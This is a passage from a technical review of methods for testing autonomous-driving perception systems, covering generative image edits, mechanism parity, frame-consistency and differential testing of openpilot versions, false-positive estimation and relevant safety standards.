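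*AutoMT*, which extracts its metamorphic relations from traffic rules, automates more of the process and starts from real recordings. Its developers took 38 traffic rules from Germany and 72 from California, and matched them with 217 short recordings from Germany and 167 from California. The program makes each test in five steps:

1. **Write the relation.** Three language models each turn a traffic rule into a sentence with a fixed form. For example, given that the car approaches an intersection, when the tool adds a red light at the roadside, then the car should slow down. The expected behaviour must be one of four: slow down, turn left, turn right or keep going as before.
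2. **Check the relation.** A language model answers three yes-or-no questions about each version, such as whether the traffic rule supports it. The program keeps the version with the best answers.
3. **Find a suitable recording.** A vision-language model describes the road, weather and objects in a recording. The program adds the car's speed and steering, and looks for a relation that fits.
4. **Edit the picture.** A diffusion model called FLUX.1-Fill adds objects, and InstructPix2Pix changes the weather or time of day.
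5. **Make a video.** A third model, VISTA, turns the edited picture into a short driving video, using the car's recorded motion.

Matching the relation to the recording avoids some wrong expectations. One relation, derived from a German traffic rule, required the car to slow down when the tool added a 50 km/h sign. An expert objected that a car already driving below 50 has no reason to slow down. *AutoMT* is designed to use such a relation only with recordings in which the car is exceeding the limit.

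The video step makes these tests less faithful to the original recording. Only one picture needs editing, and VISTA then generates the motion of everything in the scene. This keeps the added object steady from frame to frame, which DeepRoad could not guarantee because it repainted each frame separately. But a test can now give a wrong result because VISTA moved a car from the original recording in an impossible way.

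A test is then counted as valid if it passes three automatic checks: the road type is unchanged, the parts of the relation fit together, and the requested change is visible. Only 40.7% of the German tests and 47.9% of the Californian ones passed all three. The main obstacle was that the requested change was visible in only about half of the tests. This fits the earlier result for InstructPix2Pix, which seldom added snow to street photographs when asked. The checks do not cover whether a particular car, sign or lane marking has survived the edit.

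The limits for passing are also unusual because the developers derived them from how much the predictions of six driving models varied. A model passes a "slow down" test if its speed falls below the lower limit, and a "keep going" test if its speed and steering stay between the limits. One erratic model could therefore widen the limits for all six, making "slow down" tests harder to pass and "keep going" tests easier.

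The expected behavior can be debatable. *AutoMT* requires the car to slow down in snow. *A Digital Twin Framework for Metamorphic Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) also adds snow, but requires the car to follow the lane much as before. A car that keeps the same speed and steering in snow would fail the first test and pass the second. Baresi and colleagues left out snow and rain because a slippery road may call for different steering.

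### What drivers thought of the tests

Fifteen licensed drivers compared 118 of *AutoMT*'s generated follow-up videos with the originals and rated 64.5% of them above neutral. Their average rating for realism was 3.61 out of 5. All 118 had already passed the automatic checks, so more than a third of the tests accepted as valid failed to convince the drivers. The drivers often disagreed with one another, so the exact share is unreliable.

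The developers describe three videos that drivers found unrealistic:

- **Missing trees.** The tool had added a group of pedestrians crossing the road, and FLUX.1-Fill had removed some trees to make space for them. A driver noticed that the scene was no longer the same.
- **An unlikely pedestrian.** A driver objected that people rarely walk on a road like the one shown.
- **A blurry picture.** The complaint about blur concerned a video with an added yellow roadside light. The developers blame VISTA.

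The rating question mixed visual quality with consistency, so a low score can reflect missing trees, an unlikely pedestrian or blurred video, and each has a different consequence for the test. The missing trees are a failure of faithfulness. The developers reasonably reply that trees don't affect the purpose of the test, but a tool that removes trees might also remove a parked car. The unlikely pedestrian is not a fault, because a rare scene can still conform. Only the blurred video clearly lacks realism.

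The same drivers also judged whether each driving model's predicted speed or steering was reasonable.

| | Drivers found the driving unreasonable | Drivers found it reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| **Test reported a violation** | 29.3% | 14.8% |
| **Test passed** | 19.0% | 36.9% |

The developers report a false positive rate of 14.8%, calculated as a share of all the judged cases. Reported violations made up 44.1% of the cases, so about a third of the reported violations (14.8/44.1) were false positives. In one of these, the model kept its speed after the tool added snow, and the drivers thought that was safe. The drivers also objected to about a third of the passes. In one of those, the tool added a red light and the model slowed down, as the relation required, but the drivers expected it to stop.

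Overall, the tests and the drivers agreed on 66.2% of cases, compared with about 50% expected if each had given the same proportion of verdicts at random. This is modest evidence that the violations are meaningful, but agreement among the drivers was only 0.25, which makes them an unreliable standard.

With a false-positive share of a third, *AutoMT*'s higher violation rate also doesn't show that it finds more real faults than simpler methods. On the German recordings, it found violations by the driving model PilotNet in 19.1% of tests, compared with 13.1% for relations that experts had written by hand. If a third of the 19.1% are false, 12.7% remain. Some of the violations found with the hand-written relations are presumably false as well, but the human study did not include those tests.

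### Whether looking real is enough

A driving system could react differently to a photograph and a version edited by a generative model, even if the edited image keeps every lane marking and looks real to everyone. It might steer by the lane edges in the photograph but by a faint pattern in the sky of the generated image. If the two steering angles match, the test passes, although the system hardly used the road in the generated image. In another image, a similar pattern could make the system swerve, and that failure would be a false positive that no reviewer could spot.

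In *Mechanism Parity for Simulation-Based Validation of Autonomous-Driving Perception*, Safaei, Khastgir and colleagues (2026) try to measure whether a system relies on the same evidence in a real image and its synthetic counterpart, which they call mechanism parity. They search for the smallest change to an image that shifts the system's output by about a set amount, and take the pixels that change most as the decisive evidence.

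Let M(x) be the map of these changes for image x, averaged over a grid of 16 × 16 cells. The distance between a real image x_r and a synthetic one x_s is the average squared difference between their maps:

D(x_r, x_s) = (1/256) · Σ (M(x_r)ₚ − M(x_s)ₚ)²

where p runs over the 256 cells. A low distance means that the evidence is in much the same places. Suppose the evidence in the photograph is ten cells along a lane line, each with a value of 0.05, and in the synthetic picture it is ten cells of sky with the same value. Twenty cells then differ by 0.05, so the distance is 20 × 0.0025/256, or about 0.0002. That is close to the average distance in the experiments for the steering system.

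Safaei and colleagues used 96 photographs from KITTI. Each has a counterpart in Virtual KITTI 2, a set of computer graphics that reproduces some of the same streets from the same camera positions. Ten versions of a diffusion model, trained in different ways, generated pictures of the 96 scenes in the style of the graphics. The researchers then ran three fixed systems on the photographs and the generated pictures. One predicts a steering angle, one marks the area where the car can drive, and one marks lane lines. This gives 2,880 comparisons (96 × 10 × 3).

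The rank correlation between the distance and the similarity of the outputs was weak for all three systems. If matching outputs implied matching evidence, the distance would fall steadily as the outputs became more alike, and the correlation would be close to −1.

| System | Correlation between output agreement and distance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | +0.22 | 0.10 to 0.34 |
| Drivable area | −0.14 | −0.26 to −0.01 |
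| Lane lines | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.02 |

Visual similarity predicted the distance hardly any better. A standard measure of it had a correlation with the distance of at most 0.22 in either direction. The main exception was in a second experiment on 60 photographs of other scenes, where pictures that looked more like their targets had lower distances for the drivable-area system (a correlation of −0.41).

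The appearance measures compare each generated picture with the Virtual KITTI graphics, not with the photograph, and no people rated the pictures. The team classed three of the ten generators as failures because their pictures were so poor. Leaving those out slightly strengthened the unexpected positive link between outputs and evidence for steering, but did not strengthen the link for the other two systems. The study shows that similarity to a target picture is a poor guide to what the system relies on, but it doesn't test whether the same is true of edits that convince human viewers.

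### The 426 flagged cases

Safaei and colleagues also looked for individual images that seemed good but shifted the evidence. They ranked the images once by appearance and output agreement combined, and once by mismatch in evidence. Of the 2,880 comparisons, 426 (14.8%) ranked well on the first measure and badly on the second.

Ranking alone would produce most of these cases. If the two rankings were unrelated, 13.5% of the comparisons, or about 389, would still meet the rule. The excess of 37 is statistically significant but small. The team also warns against comparing the share of pictures that rank well on each side. Fewer pictures rank well for evidence because that ranking uses the worse of two scores, while the ranking for appearance and output uses the average of two.

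Ranks also don't measure absolute quality. One published example of high apparent quality has a lane-line agreement of 0.20, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. It ranks well only because the average was 0.12. A set of excellent pictures could produce as many flagged cases as a set of bad ones. Fixed cut-offs don't remove the problem either. One generator passed the steering check on 61.5% of pictures at one cut-off and 91.7% at a looser one.

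A more direct experiment suggests that the distance does detect real differences in which part of the image the system relies on. The team trained one copy of the steering system to read its answer from a small patch in the corner of the image, and another to ignore the patch and use the road. They set the patch so that both copies agreed equally well with the original system. The distance from the original was 2.1 times as large for the copy that read the patch, and that copy's map highlighted the patch in all 60 test images.

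That copy had been built to rely on a single obvious patch, and ordinary differences are harder to locate. When the team computed the maps by a second method, the two sets of distances agreed well for the drivable-area system (0.87) but hardly at all for steering (0.13) or lane lines (0.11). The steering and lane-line systems account for 310 of the 426 flagged cases, so many of those cases might change if the maps were computed differently.

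Safaei and colleagues therefore recommend the measure for screening. A large distance is a reason to inspect a picture, but a small one does not show that the system is safe. A companion study, *C-DFF* (2026), groups the evidence by object type, which can help an engineer decide where to look. Poles, traffic lights and vegetation mattered less to the systems in the generated pictures than in the photographs across the 96 scenes.

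The same maps might help to sort reported failures, although none of these studies tried this. If a system fails after a background edit, and the decisive evidence has moved from the road to a repainted hillside, the failure deserves a closer look before anyone counts it as a fault on real roads. Each map takes about a second to compute, so comparing the maps of the original and edited images for 1,000 failures would take little more than half an hour. The comparison would be much harder to interpret for edits that are supposed to change the answer, because the decisive evidence should move to an added pedestrian when the system detects one.

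## Tests on unaltered recordings

Testing on unaltered recordings avoids editing errors such as floating cars, missing shadows and vanished lane markings. But without an edit, the tester has no known change from which to work out the expected output. The tester can instead compare the system's outputs on neighbouring frames of the same video, or run several versions of the system on the same images and look for disagreements.

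### Neighbouring frames of one video

Metamorphic testing of video software normally involves running the system on a video and an altered copy. In *In-place metamorphic testing and exploration*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2022) instead treat each frame of a single unaltered video as a test case and check relations between the frames. When they applied this method to the camera module of Baidu's Apollo, they found previously unknown failures, including missed and incorrectly detected objects.

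A simple relation of this kind is that a detected vehicle should not vanish for a single frame. If Dₜ is the set of objects that the system detects in frame t, then for any object o:

if o ∈ Dₜ₋₁ and o ∈ Dₜ₊₁, then o ∈ Dₜ

The reverse is also useful, since an object that appears in one frame and in neither of its neighbours is probably a phantom detection.

In *Metamorphic testing harness for the Baidu Apollo perception-camera module*, Zhang, Towey and colleagues tested the same module in the more usual way, by altering the images. They brightened one region of the driving scenes and found that Apollo identified obstacles inconsistently. That may be a real weakness, but someone would have to judge whether real light could have brightened that region alone, a judgment the in-place method doesn't require.

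Testing on unaltered recordings can still produce false positives, because the expected answer can be wrong. A passing lorry or a windscreen wiper can hide a car for a frame or two, and the system is then right not to report it. The oracle can also be too strict when it matches boxes between frames. Suppose a crossing car's box is 40 pixels wide and moves 20 pixels sideways between frames. The two boxes have an IoU of 20/60, or 0.33, so an oracle that requires at least 0.5 would report that the car had vanished, although the system detected it both times. To prevent both mistakes, a tester could predict the box's position from its earlier motion, and not require a detection when something nearer covers that position.

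Like other tests that compare a system only with itself, this one misses persistent errors, such as a pedestrian Apollo never detects or a nonexistent object it reports in every frame. It is best at finding detections that flicker in and out, although Apollo's tracker may fill in such short gaps.

Zhou and colleagues point out that the method is also suited to detecting errors while the software is running. The relation above would detect them one frame late, or about 0.07 seconds at 15 frames a second, because it needs frame t + 1.

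### Several versions of the same software

Differential testing runs comparable programs on the same input and treats any difference between their outputs as a possible bug. A company that updates its driving system can compare the new version with older ones, so it doesn't need to write a second system. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) recommends the technique for this situation because it shows where an update has improved or worsened the system's behaviour.

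*A Differential Testing Framework to Identify Critical AV Failures Leveraging Arbitrary Inputs* (Woodlief, Hildebrandt and Elbaum, 2025) applies differential testing to openpilot, comma.ai's driver-assistance software, which steers by camera. Its framework, DiffTest4AV, compared five versions of openpilot on three image datasets. The aim was to use the growing public collections of driving images, which contain many rare scenes but no rule for telling correct driving from incorrect.

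In *ODD-diLLMma*, the same three researchers, Hildebrandt, Woodlief and Elbaum, ran a simpler comparison that shows how much disagreement to expect. They ran three versions of openpilot from 2022 and 2023 on about 84 hours of video, or 4.6 million images. Two of the three datasets came from comma.ai, and the third consisted of 50 dashcam videos from around the world. An image counted as a failure if the steering angles of any two versions differed by more than 45°, and as a pass if all three were within 1° of each other. About 2% of the images failed, 13% passed, and the remaining 85% were undecided.

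Hildebrandt and colleagues acknowledge that the 45° threshold may not fully capture true failures. Like DeepTest's λ rule, the threshold does not vary with the road, so it would count a 50° disagreement at walking pace in a car park as a failure, but not a 20° disagreement on a motorway.

The roughly 92,000 failing images also represent fewer separate failures, because one disagreement can span many consecutive images. At roughly 15 images a second, they amount to about 100 minutes of video. If a typical disagreement lasted two seconds, there would be only about 3,000 disagreements.

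### Severity, confidence and duration

Many steering angles may be acceptable for the same image, so DiffTest4AV requires more than a large difference between them. It uses statistical analysis to identify meaningful differences, then rates their severity because there are too many rare scenes for anyone to examine every difference. Finally, it looks for errors that persist over successive images, since the software keeps issuing new commands and a momentary error may have no effect on the car. Woodlief and colleagues report that it found severe, long-lasting and statistically well-supported failures in openpilot.

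A much simplified rule, invented for illustration, shows what each of these conditions removes. Severity is the largest gap between any two of the five versions. Confidence is the distance between the outlying version and the average of the other four, divided by the standard deviation of those four. The rule reports a failure if severity stays above 45° and confidence stays above 3 for more than a second.

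| Steering angles of the five versions | Severity | Confidence | Duration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0°, 2.1°, 2.0°, 2.1°, 4.0° | 2° | 34 | 2 s | Dropped: too mild |
| −40°, −20°, 0°, 20°, 40° | 80° | 1.9 | 2 s | Dropped: no clear odd one out |
| 2°, 3°, 2°, 4°, 50° | 48° | 49 | 0.07 s | Dropped: too short |
| 2°, 3°, 2°, 4°, 50° | 48° | 49 | 2 s | Reported |

Dropping the first case is clearly right, because both angles may keep the car in its lane. Dropping the third is also reasonable, because a car at 100 km/h travels less than 2 metres in the time covered by one image, compared with 56 metres in two seconds.

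The second case is harder to judge. In an open car park, five different paths might all be safe, so reporting a failure would be a false positive. But the paths could be just as scattered if all five versions had failed to detect where the road went, and a developer would want to know about that. A tester could list such cases separately for human review.

Two seconds of disagreement in a recording also doesn't necessarily mean a two-second swerve on the road, because the recorded car doesn't follow any version's steering. If one version steers towards the kerb, the next image still shows the car in the middle of its lane. On a real road the car would have moved, and the changed view might have led the software to correct itself or swerve further.

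### Real images outside the system's limits

Every driving system has an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which its maker intends it to work. According to openpilot's published limits, it may not function as intended at intersections, on sharp curves or in poor visibility, among other conditions. Hildebrandt and colleagues drew 250 failing and 250 passing images at random from each dataset and checked each one for 11 such conditions.

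| Dataset | Hours of video | Failing images outside the limits | Passing images outside the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| comma.ai, 2016 | 7 | 69% | 24% |
| comma.ai, 2k19 | 34 | 74% | 11% |
| Dashcam videos | 43 | 82% | 45% |

If failures outside the system's stated limits are not its fault, between 69% and 82% of the sampled failures were false positives. That is about twice the share estimated for semImFuzz, although nobody had altered the content of these images. Using real input therefore doesn't guarantee a fair test. But a driver may leave openpilot on at an intersection, so someone studying how people use the software would want to keep those failures.

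The limits are vague. The three researchers had to discuss their disagreements, write extra rules and review all the images again. One image showed a hiking trail, which was technically within the limits because nothing in them excluded it.

The paper's headline finding is that 46.4% and 42.4% of the sampled images from comma.ai's own datasets were outside the limits. But half of each sample consisted of failing images, whereas passes outnumbered failures by 13 to 2 overall. If that ratio holds in each dataset, the corrected shares are about 30% and 20%. This correction still excludes the 85% of images that neither passed nor failed.

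Sorting the failures by hand is slow, so the team tried using language models that can interpret images. On the 2016 dataset, GPT-4V selected 25 of the 250 failing images, and 19 of those (76%) were within the limits, compared with 31% of the unsorted set. However, it missed the other 58 failures within the limits. Vicuna, an open model, was given carefully chosen prompts and found 53 of the 66 such failures in the 2k19 dataset, but a developer would have had to look at 156 images to confirm them. Both models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better.

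### Footage from another camera

A dashcam image is conforming in the sense that some real sensor recorded it, but openpilot's own camera might never produce such an image, even on the same street. For tests of a particular vehicle, the definition should probably require that the vehicle's own sensor could have recorded the input.

Hildebrandt and colleagues dealt with this by adjusting all the videos to the resolution and frame rate that openpilot requires. *Scalpel* (2025) similarly scales and crops photographs from KITTI to fit the driving system, but it looks for bugs in the software frameworks that run neural networks, by checking whether two frameworks produce the same output. A photograph from an unfamiliar camera doesn't invalidate that comparison, because the frameworks should still agree, whereas a steering test depends on what the image shows and where it was taken from.

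Changing the resolution does not correct for a different lens. Suppose the system expects a camera with a 60° field of view, and the dashcam has one of 90°. For an image W pixels wide, the focal length in pixels is

f = (W/2) / tan(field of view / 2)

This gives 0.87W for the expected camera and 0.50W for the dashcam. Once both images have the same width, a car in the dashcam image is 0.58 times as large as the system expects, so at 20 metres it looks like a car at 35 metres. A tester who knows both fields of view could fix this by cropping the image to its middle 58%, but cropping would not fix a difference in mounting height. If the dashcam sits 1.5 metres above a flat road and the system assumes 1.2, a car that touches the road 20 metres away appears to touch it 16 metres away.

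Such distortions can make the versions disagree when none of them would fail with the right camera. They can also mislead all the versions in the same way, so the test passes. The published estimates imply that the dashcam videos produced roughly 60,000 of the 92,000 failing images, although they make up only about half of the footage. The unfamiliar cameras may be partly responsible, but so may the driving conditions, since the videos show mostly city driving with many intersections. A tester could separate the two explanations by mounting a dashcam next to openpilot's own camera and recording the same drive with both. Disagreements that appear only in the dashcam's recording would be due to the camera.

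### Deciding which version is wrong

Hildebrandt and colleagues note that when versions disagree, either an earlier version could not handle the image or the latest one has become worse. Only the second case is a fault in the software the company is about to release.

This can produce many false positives. Suppose the old version steers badly on 1,000 images. The update fixes 100 of these errors, leaves the other 900 unchanged, and introduces 20 new ones. The test reports 120 disagreements, of which 100 are errors the company has already fixed. If the system under test is the new version, 83% of the reported disagreements are false positives. The test also misses 900 of the new version's 920 errors.

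Comparing five versions provides more information than comparing two. If the three oldest versions produce one output and the two newest produce another, the change probably came with the fourth version, and a developer can look at what that update altered. A majority vote is less trustworthy, because four versions might drive straight towards a parked lorry while the newest has learned to go around it, and the vote would mark the newest as wrong.

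The in-place method might help here, although neither team reports combining the two. If one version's steering jumps back and forth between neighbouring frames while the others change smoothly, the unsteady version is more likely to be wrong. This is only a hint, because a version can steer smoothly in the wrong direction.

Comparing the versions cannot reveal an error that they all share, and versions from one company are likely to share many errors because they tend to have similar designs and training data. If none of the five recognises an overturned lorry, all five may steer straight ahead within 1° of each other. The image then counts as a pass, which Hildebrandt and colleagues describe as a strong indication of correct behaviour. An independently developed system would make a better comparison, if the tester could get one that works with the same camera.

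### Events that nobody recorded

Tests on unaltered recordings give up some novelty for their realism, because they can only include events that happened in front of a camera. If an event occurs at random, once in every r hours of driving on average, the chance that h hours of video contain it at least once is

1 − e^(−h/r)

An event that occurs once in 1,000 hours has about an 8% chance of appearing in 84 hours of video. A tester would need about 3,000 hours to be 95% sure of having at least one example.

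Large companies can collect that much quickly. According to comma.ai, its users were driving more than 500,000 miles a week in 2021. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that is almost 17,000 hours a week, which would include about 17 such events. Differential testing needs no labels, so a company with enough computing power could search all of this footage for disagreements. But at that rate, an event that occurs once in 100 million miles would take about four years to turn up.

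Some situations are rare in recordings, however much people drive. Drivers mostly keep their cars in the lane, so recordings seldom show the view from a car that has begun to drift towards the kerb. A driving system must handle that view whenever it makes a steering error. A tester also can't change one detail of a recorded scene and keep the rest. If the system detects a pedestrian at the roadside, the recording can't show whether it would have detected the same pedestrian two metres further left, half hidden by a parked van. Testing that requires an edited image, a simulator or a staged scene.

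## From reported failures to a safety claim

A team that tests rare events by editing recordings gets a count of reported failures, which other people use to plan repairs, compare software versions or argue that the car is safe. Suppose a campaign of 10,000 altered images produces 400 reported failures, of which 160 come from nonconforming images and the other 240 reveal real faults.

### Wasted repairs and misleading improvements

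The count of reported failures is two thirds too high. Editing tools make some kinds of edits worse than others, which inflates the counts unevenly across kinds of failure and can mislead an engineer deciding what to repair first.

| Failure | Reported | Nonconforming | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed pedestrians | 180 | 120 | 60 |
| Lorries labelled as buildings | 120 | 15 | 105 |
| Missed distant cars | 100 | 25 | 75 |
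| All | 400 | 160 | 240 |

Missed pedestrians are the most common failure before the review and the least common after it. The team may still fix that fault first because missing a pedestrian is so dangerous, but it would be wrong to conclude that the system fails most often on pedestrians. Unreviewed failure counts also distort comparisons between systems, as they did with EfficientPS and NVIDIA SemSeg.

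Automatic summaries can make false positives harder to notice. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, 2025) condensed about 2,600 results from simulated driving tests into at most 30 readable rules. One rule links worse behaviour in an updated driving system to slow driving with a pedestrian very close on the left. Four industry experts each rated ten such rules, and in 30 of the 40 ratings they judged the rule considerably or very useful for choosing what to test. But if an editing tool pasted nearby pedestrians badly, the same method could produce much the same rule, and nothing in it would show an engineer that the tool was the cause.

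Retraining can make false positives disappear without making the car safer. If the team retrains its system on all 400 failures, the network may learn that a sharp cut-out edge means "pedestrian". It might then pass all 160 impossible tests but only 60 of the 240 real ones. Reported failures would fall by 55%, but real failures would fall by only 25%. Wrong labels can also do harm, because a network trained to report a cyclist whom fog has completely hidden is learning to produce phantom detections.

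Unrealistic images do not always harm training. SegFormer, for example, improved in separately rendered fog after training on artificial weather. The team can check whether the images harmed its own system by testing the retrained version on unaltered recordings held out of the training data.

### Estimating false positives from a sample

At 30 seconds per image, one person could review all 400 failures in about three hours and 20 minutes. MetaOD's 38,345 failures would take 320 hours, so for a campaign of that size it makes sense to review a random sample.

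Say the team draws 40 of the 400 failures and finds that 16 are nonconforming. The estimated false-positive share is 40%, but another 40 images would probably give a slightly different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard way of expressing this uncertainty, contains every true share π that is reasonably compatible with the observed share p in a sample of size n:

|p − π| ≤ z · √(π(1 − π)/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. Squaring both sides and solving for π gives the two ends of the interval:

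π = [p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.4 and n = 40, the interval is (0.448 ± 0.159)/1.096, or about 26% to 55%. So between 45% and 74% of the reports are genuine, or roughly 180 to 295 failures. Reviewing 160 images and finding the same 40% share of false positives would narrow the range to about 210 to 270.

The interval is especially useful when a sample contains no false positives. One of the 0% figures for semImFuzz may be based on only three images, and a sample of three with no false positives is compatible with a true share as high as 56%.

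The calculation assumes that every report had the same chance of selection. Woodlief and colleagues reviewed all the large drops in accuracy but only a tenth of the moderate ones, which is sensible but requires a different calculation. Suppose 40 of the 400 failures are large drops and 24 of those are false positives. The team reviews 36 of the other 360 and finds nine false positives, which suggests about 90 among the 360. The overall estimate is (24 + 90)/400, or 28.5%. Dividing the 33 false positives found by the 76 images reviewed would give 43%.

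Reviewers also make mistakes. If they reject a share c of the nonconforming images and a share m of the conforming ones, the share they reject overall is p = cπ + m(1 − π), so

π = (p − m)/(c − m)

If reviewers catch 90% of the bad images but also reject 20% of the good ones, an observed 40% share of bad images would mean a true share of 29%. If they catch 70% and wrongly reject 5%, the true share would be 54%. That would leave 286 genuine failures in the first case and 185 in the second, so plausible reviewer errors can affect the estimate as much as the small sample does.

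A team can estimate m by mixing in unaltered photographs, and c by adding images it has deliberately spoiled, for example by making a car too small. The reviewers should check the expected answer and the tolerance as well as the image.

### Passes that give false confidence

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead. It creates false alarms when it reports failures that do not occur in reality, and false confidence when it is more forgiving than reality and misses real failures. Altered recordings carry the same two risks.

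Correcting only the false alarms can increase false confidence. Suppose the team also reviews 100 of the 9,600 passes and finds that 20 are nonconforming. Then about 1,920 of the passes provide no evidence about real scenes.

| Calculation | Failures | Tests | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported | 400 | 10,000 | 4.0% |
| False positives removed from the failures only | 240 | 10,000 | 2.4% |
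| Nonconforming tests removed altogether | 240 | 7,920 | 3.0% |

The middle row makes the system seem better on conforming images than it is, even though the correction looks careful. The team no longer counts impossible images as failures, but it still counts the ones the system passed as successes.

Other passes come from tests that were too easy. Uniform haze leaves a distant pedestrian much too clear, and V2XGen's inserted cars line up almost perfectly across several vehicles' scans. Reviewers who look only for obvious flaws may accept such inputs.

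A large number of passes can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 150,000 tests, that is one in 50,000. But semImFuzz made its 150,000 images from only 3,433 photographs. If each photograph counted as one independent test, the limit would be about one in 1,100. The right figure is probably between the two, depending on how much the edits change what the system has to do. Lambertenghi and colleagues also warn that results are not independent evidence when the tests share modelling errors.

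### Alarms that disappear on a second run

Some false positives come from an unstable test set-up. Yousefizadeh and colleagues ran two versions of the driving system InterFuser in the Carla simulator. In a typical test, they added a pedestrian and checked that the car slowed down. They measured how badly each version broke the rule being tested and raised an alarm when the two measurements differed by more than 0.2.

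The same simulated scene can play out differently each time, so they ran suspicious cases twice more and kept the median of the three results. This removed 53 of 412 alarms (12.9%), and 219 of 1,581 (13.9%) across all the search methods they compared. Both percentages are false-positive shares that mainly cover alarms caused by the simulator's instability.

Even some of those alarms can remain after the check. If a harmless scene raises an alarm in 30% of runs and has already done so once, the median of the three runs stays above the limit whenever at least one of the two new runs raises it again. The chance of that is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. More runs would help, though an intermittent alarm may also be a real fault. The procedure is also one-sided, because it doesn't rerun tests that show no violation the first time.

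Rerunning a test doesn't show whether its image depicts a possible scene. A saved image contains the same pixels every time, and a fixed network normally gives the same answer, so all 160 nonconforming failures in the invented campaign would recur in every rerun. A team that reported its failures as "reproduced three times" would have ruled out instability but not impossible scenes. Lambertenghi and colleagues make the same point about simulation, where repeated runs reduce random variation but not systematic modelling errors.

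### Test frequency and road frequency

The corrected failure rate of 3.0% in the invented campaign is still not a failure rate on the road, because the editing tool doesn't produce situations as often as traffic does. Let f(s) be the chance that the system fails in situation s. If g(s) is that situation's share of the tests and r(s) its share of the images a car records in normal driving, then

failure rate in the tests = Σ g(s) · f(s)

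failure rate on the road = Σ r(s) · f(s)

The next table gives invented values for a system that would fail about 3% of the tests.

| Situation | Chance of failure | Share of tests | Share of road images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | 0.1% | 50% | 98.9% |
| Pedestrian partly hidden by a vehicle | 4% | 40% | 1% |
| Vehicle in an unusual position | 14% | 10% | 0.1% |
| **Overall failure rate** | | **3.05%** | **0.15%** |

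The system fails twenty times as often in the tests as on the road, even though every test is conforming and every failure is real. A good tool for finding faults should concentrate on difficult situations, so this difference is not a flaw in the tool. The test rate could also be lower than the road rate, for example if the system fails badly in low sun and the tool never produces low sun.

In principle, a team can correct for this by giving each test the weight r(s)/g(s). But the team needs to know how common each situation is on the road, which is hardest to measure for rare situations. If partly hidden pedestrians appear in 3% of road images instead of 1%, the estimated road rate rises from 0.15% to 0.23%. Weighting also can't help with situations the tool never produces. The pedestrians within each group also need to be typical, but a tool may put most of them where people seldom stand.

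Searching for failures makes the mismatch worse, because the search collects the situations in which the system does badly. Yousefizadeh and colleagues measured the effect of keeping a search closer to ordinary driving. They started it from about 800 scenes recorded during earlier simulated drives and penalised scenes that differed too much from those. The average distance from the recorded scenes fell by 47%, but the search found 34% fewer distinct differences between the two versions, and those it found were 35% less severe on average. Even the closer scenes would not give a road failure rate, since a scene can resemble a recorded one and still be rare.

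A failure rate per image also can't be read as an accident rate. At ten images a second, 0.15% amounts to about 55 failures an hour. If they are scattered, the car's tracker may smooth over most of them, but 55 in a row would leave the car without a correct view for more than five seconds. The effect also depends on how the car responds, which a fixed recording can't show, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note.

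### How seldom researchers compare verdicts with reality

Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies that measure or try to reduce the gap between simulation and reality in driving tests. They chose these from 4,195 publications dated 2018 or later. Most of the studies concern simulators, and only one reduces the gap by compositing images, the technique closest to semImFuzz's, so the review is indirect evidence about altered recordings.

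The studies measure sensor data far more often than safety outcomes. A study can appear in more than one row of the table.

| What the study measures | Studies | Share of 235 |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data or perception | 107 | 46% |
| The driving system's behaviour or path | 96 | 41% |
| The vehicle's motion, such as acceleration | 37 | 16% |
| Safety outcomes, such as collisions | 34 | 14% |

Only eight of the 34 studies of safety outcomes report how often the system passed or failed, or how often it had to hand over control. Sixty-one studies combine at least two of the four kinds of measurement, and three combine all four. But a study can measure both image quality and collisions without showing that one affects the other. Lambertenghi and colleagues could not determine how many studies trace a flaw in the simulation to a changed test verdict.

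Making a simulation more realistic may not change a test's verdict. A more convincing sky, for example, may not affect the steering, but a small timing error can turn a pass into a failure when the car only just stops in time. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore want researchers to run matching tests in simulation and reality and report both the failures that occur only in simulation and those that occur only in reality.

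A similar experiment is possible with altered recordings. A fixed camera could record the same street in clear weather and in real fog. The tester would then add artificial fog to the clear images and run the system on both foggy versions. With 200 invented pairs, the results might look like this:

| | Fails in real fog | Passes in real fog |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails in artificial fog** | 12 | 8 |
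| **Passes in artificial fog** | 6 | 174 |

Eight of the 20 failures in artificial fog (40%) are false alarms. The tests in artificial fog also miss six of the 18 failures in real fog, or a third. This false confidence is easy to overlook because those six are only a small part of the 180 passes.

This would measure the fog filter's effect on verdicts without asking anyone whether the pictures look real. Moving traffic would differ between the two recordings, so parked cars and dummies would make better subjects. Each kind of edit would need its own experiment. Matching verdicts could still depend on different parts of the image, which is the concern behind mechanism parity.

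### What the standards and regulations require

The main international standard for this kind of failure is ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). It covers hazards that arise even though nothing in the car has broken, such as when a system cannot correctly perceive its surroundings. It has separate clauses on verifying sensing, evaluating known scenarios and evaluating unknown ones. The introduction gives examples of suitable evidence, including simulation, long-term vehicle tests and the "injection of potential triggering conditions", meaning conditions that can set off a hazard.

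Adding fog to a recording seems to fit that last example, but neither the introduction nor the scope mentions altered recordings. A manufacturer would therefore have to explain why its altered images are good evidence. The 2022 edition is still current in December 2026, but ISO is preparing a second edition. The Serbian standards institute's catalogue lists it as a working draft, with a status date of 3 July 2026.

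The United Nations also adopted a package of rules for automated driving in June 2026, including a new UN Regulation, No. 185, and a related global technical regulation. Manufacturers will need audited safety management systems, and their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria (UN News, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global regulation, lists virtual, track and real-world tests, as well as a safety case, a documented argument that the system can drive safely.

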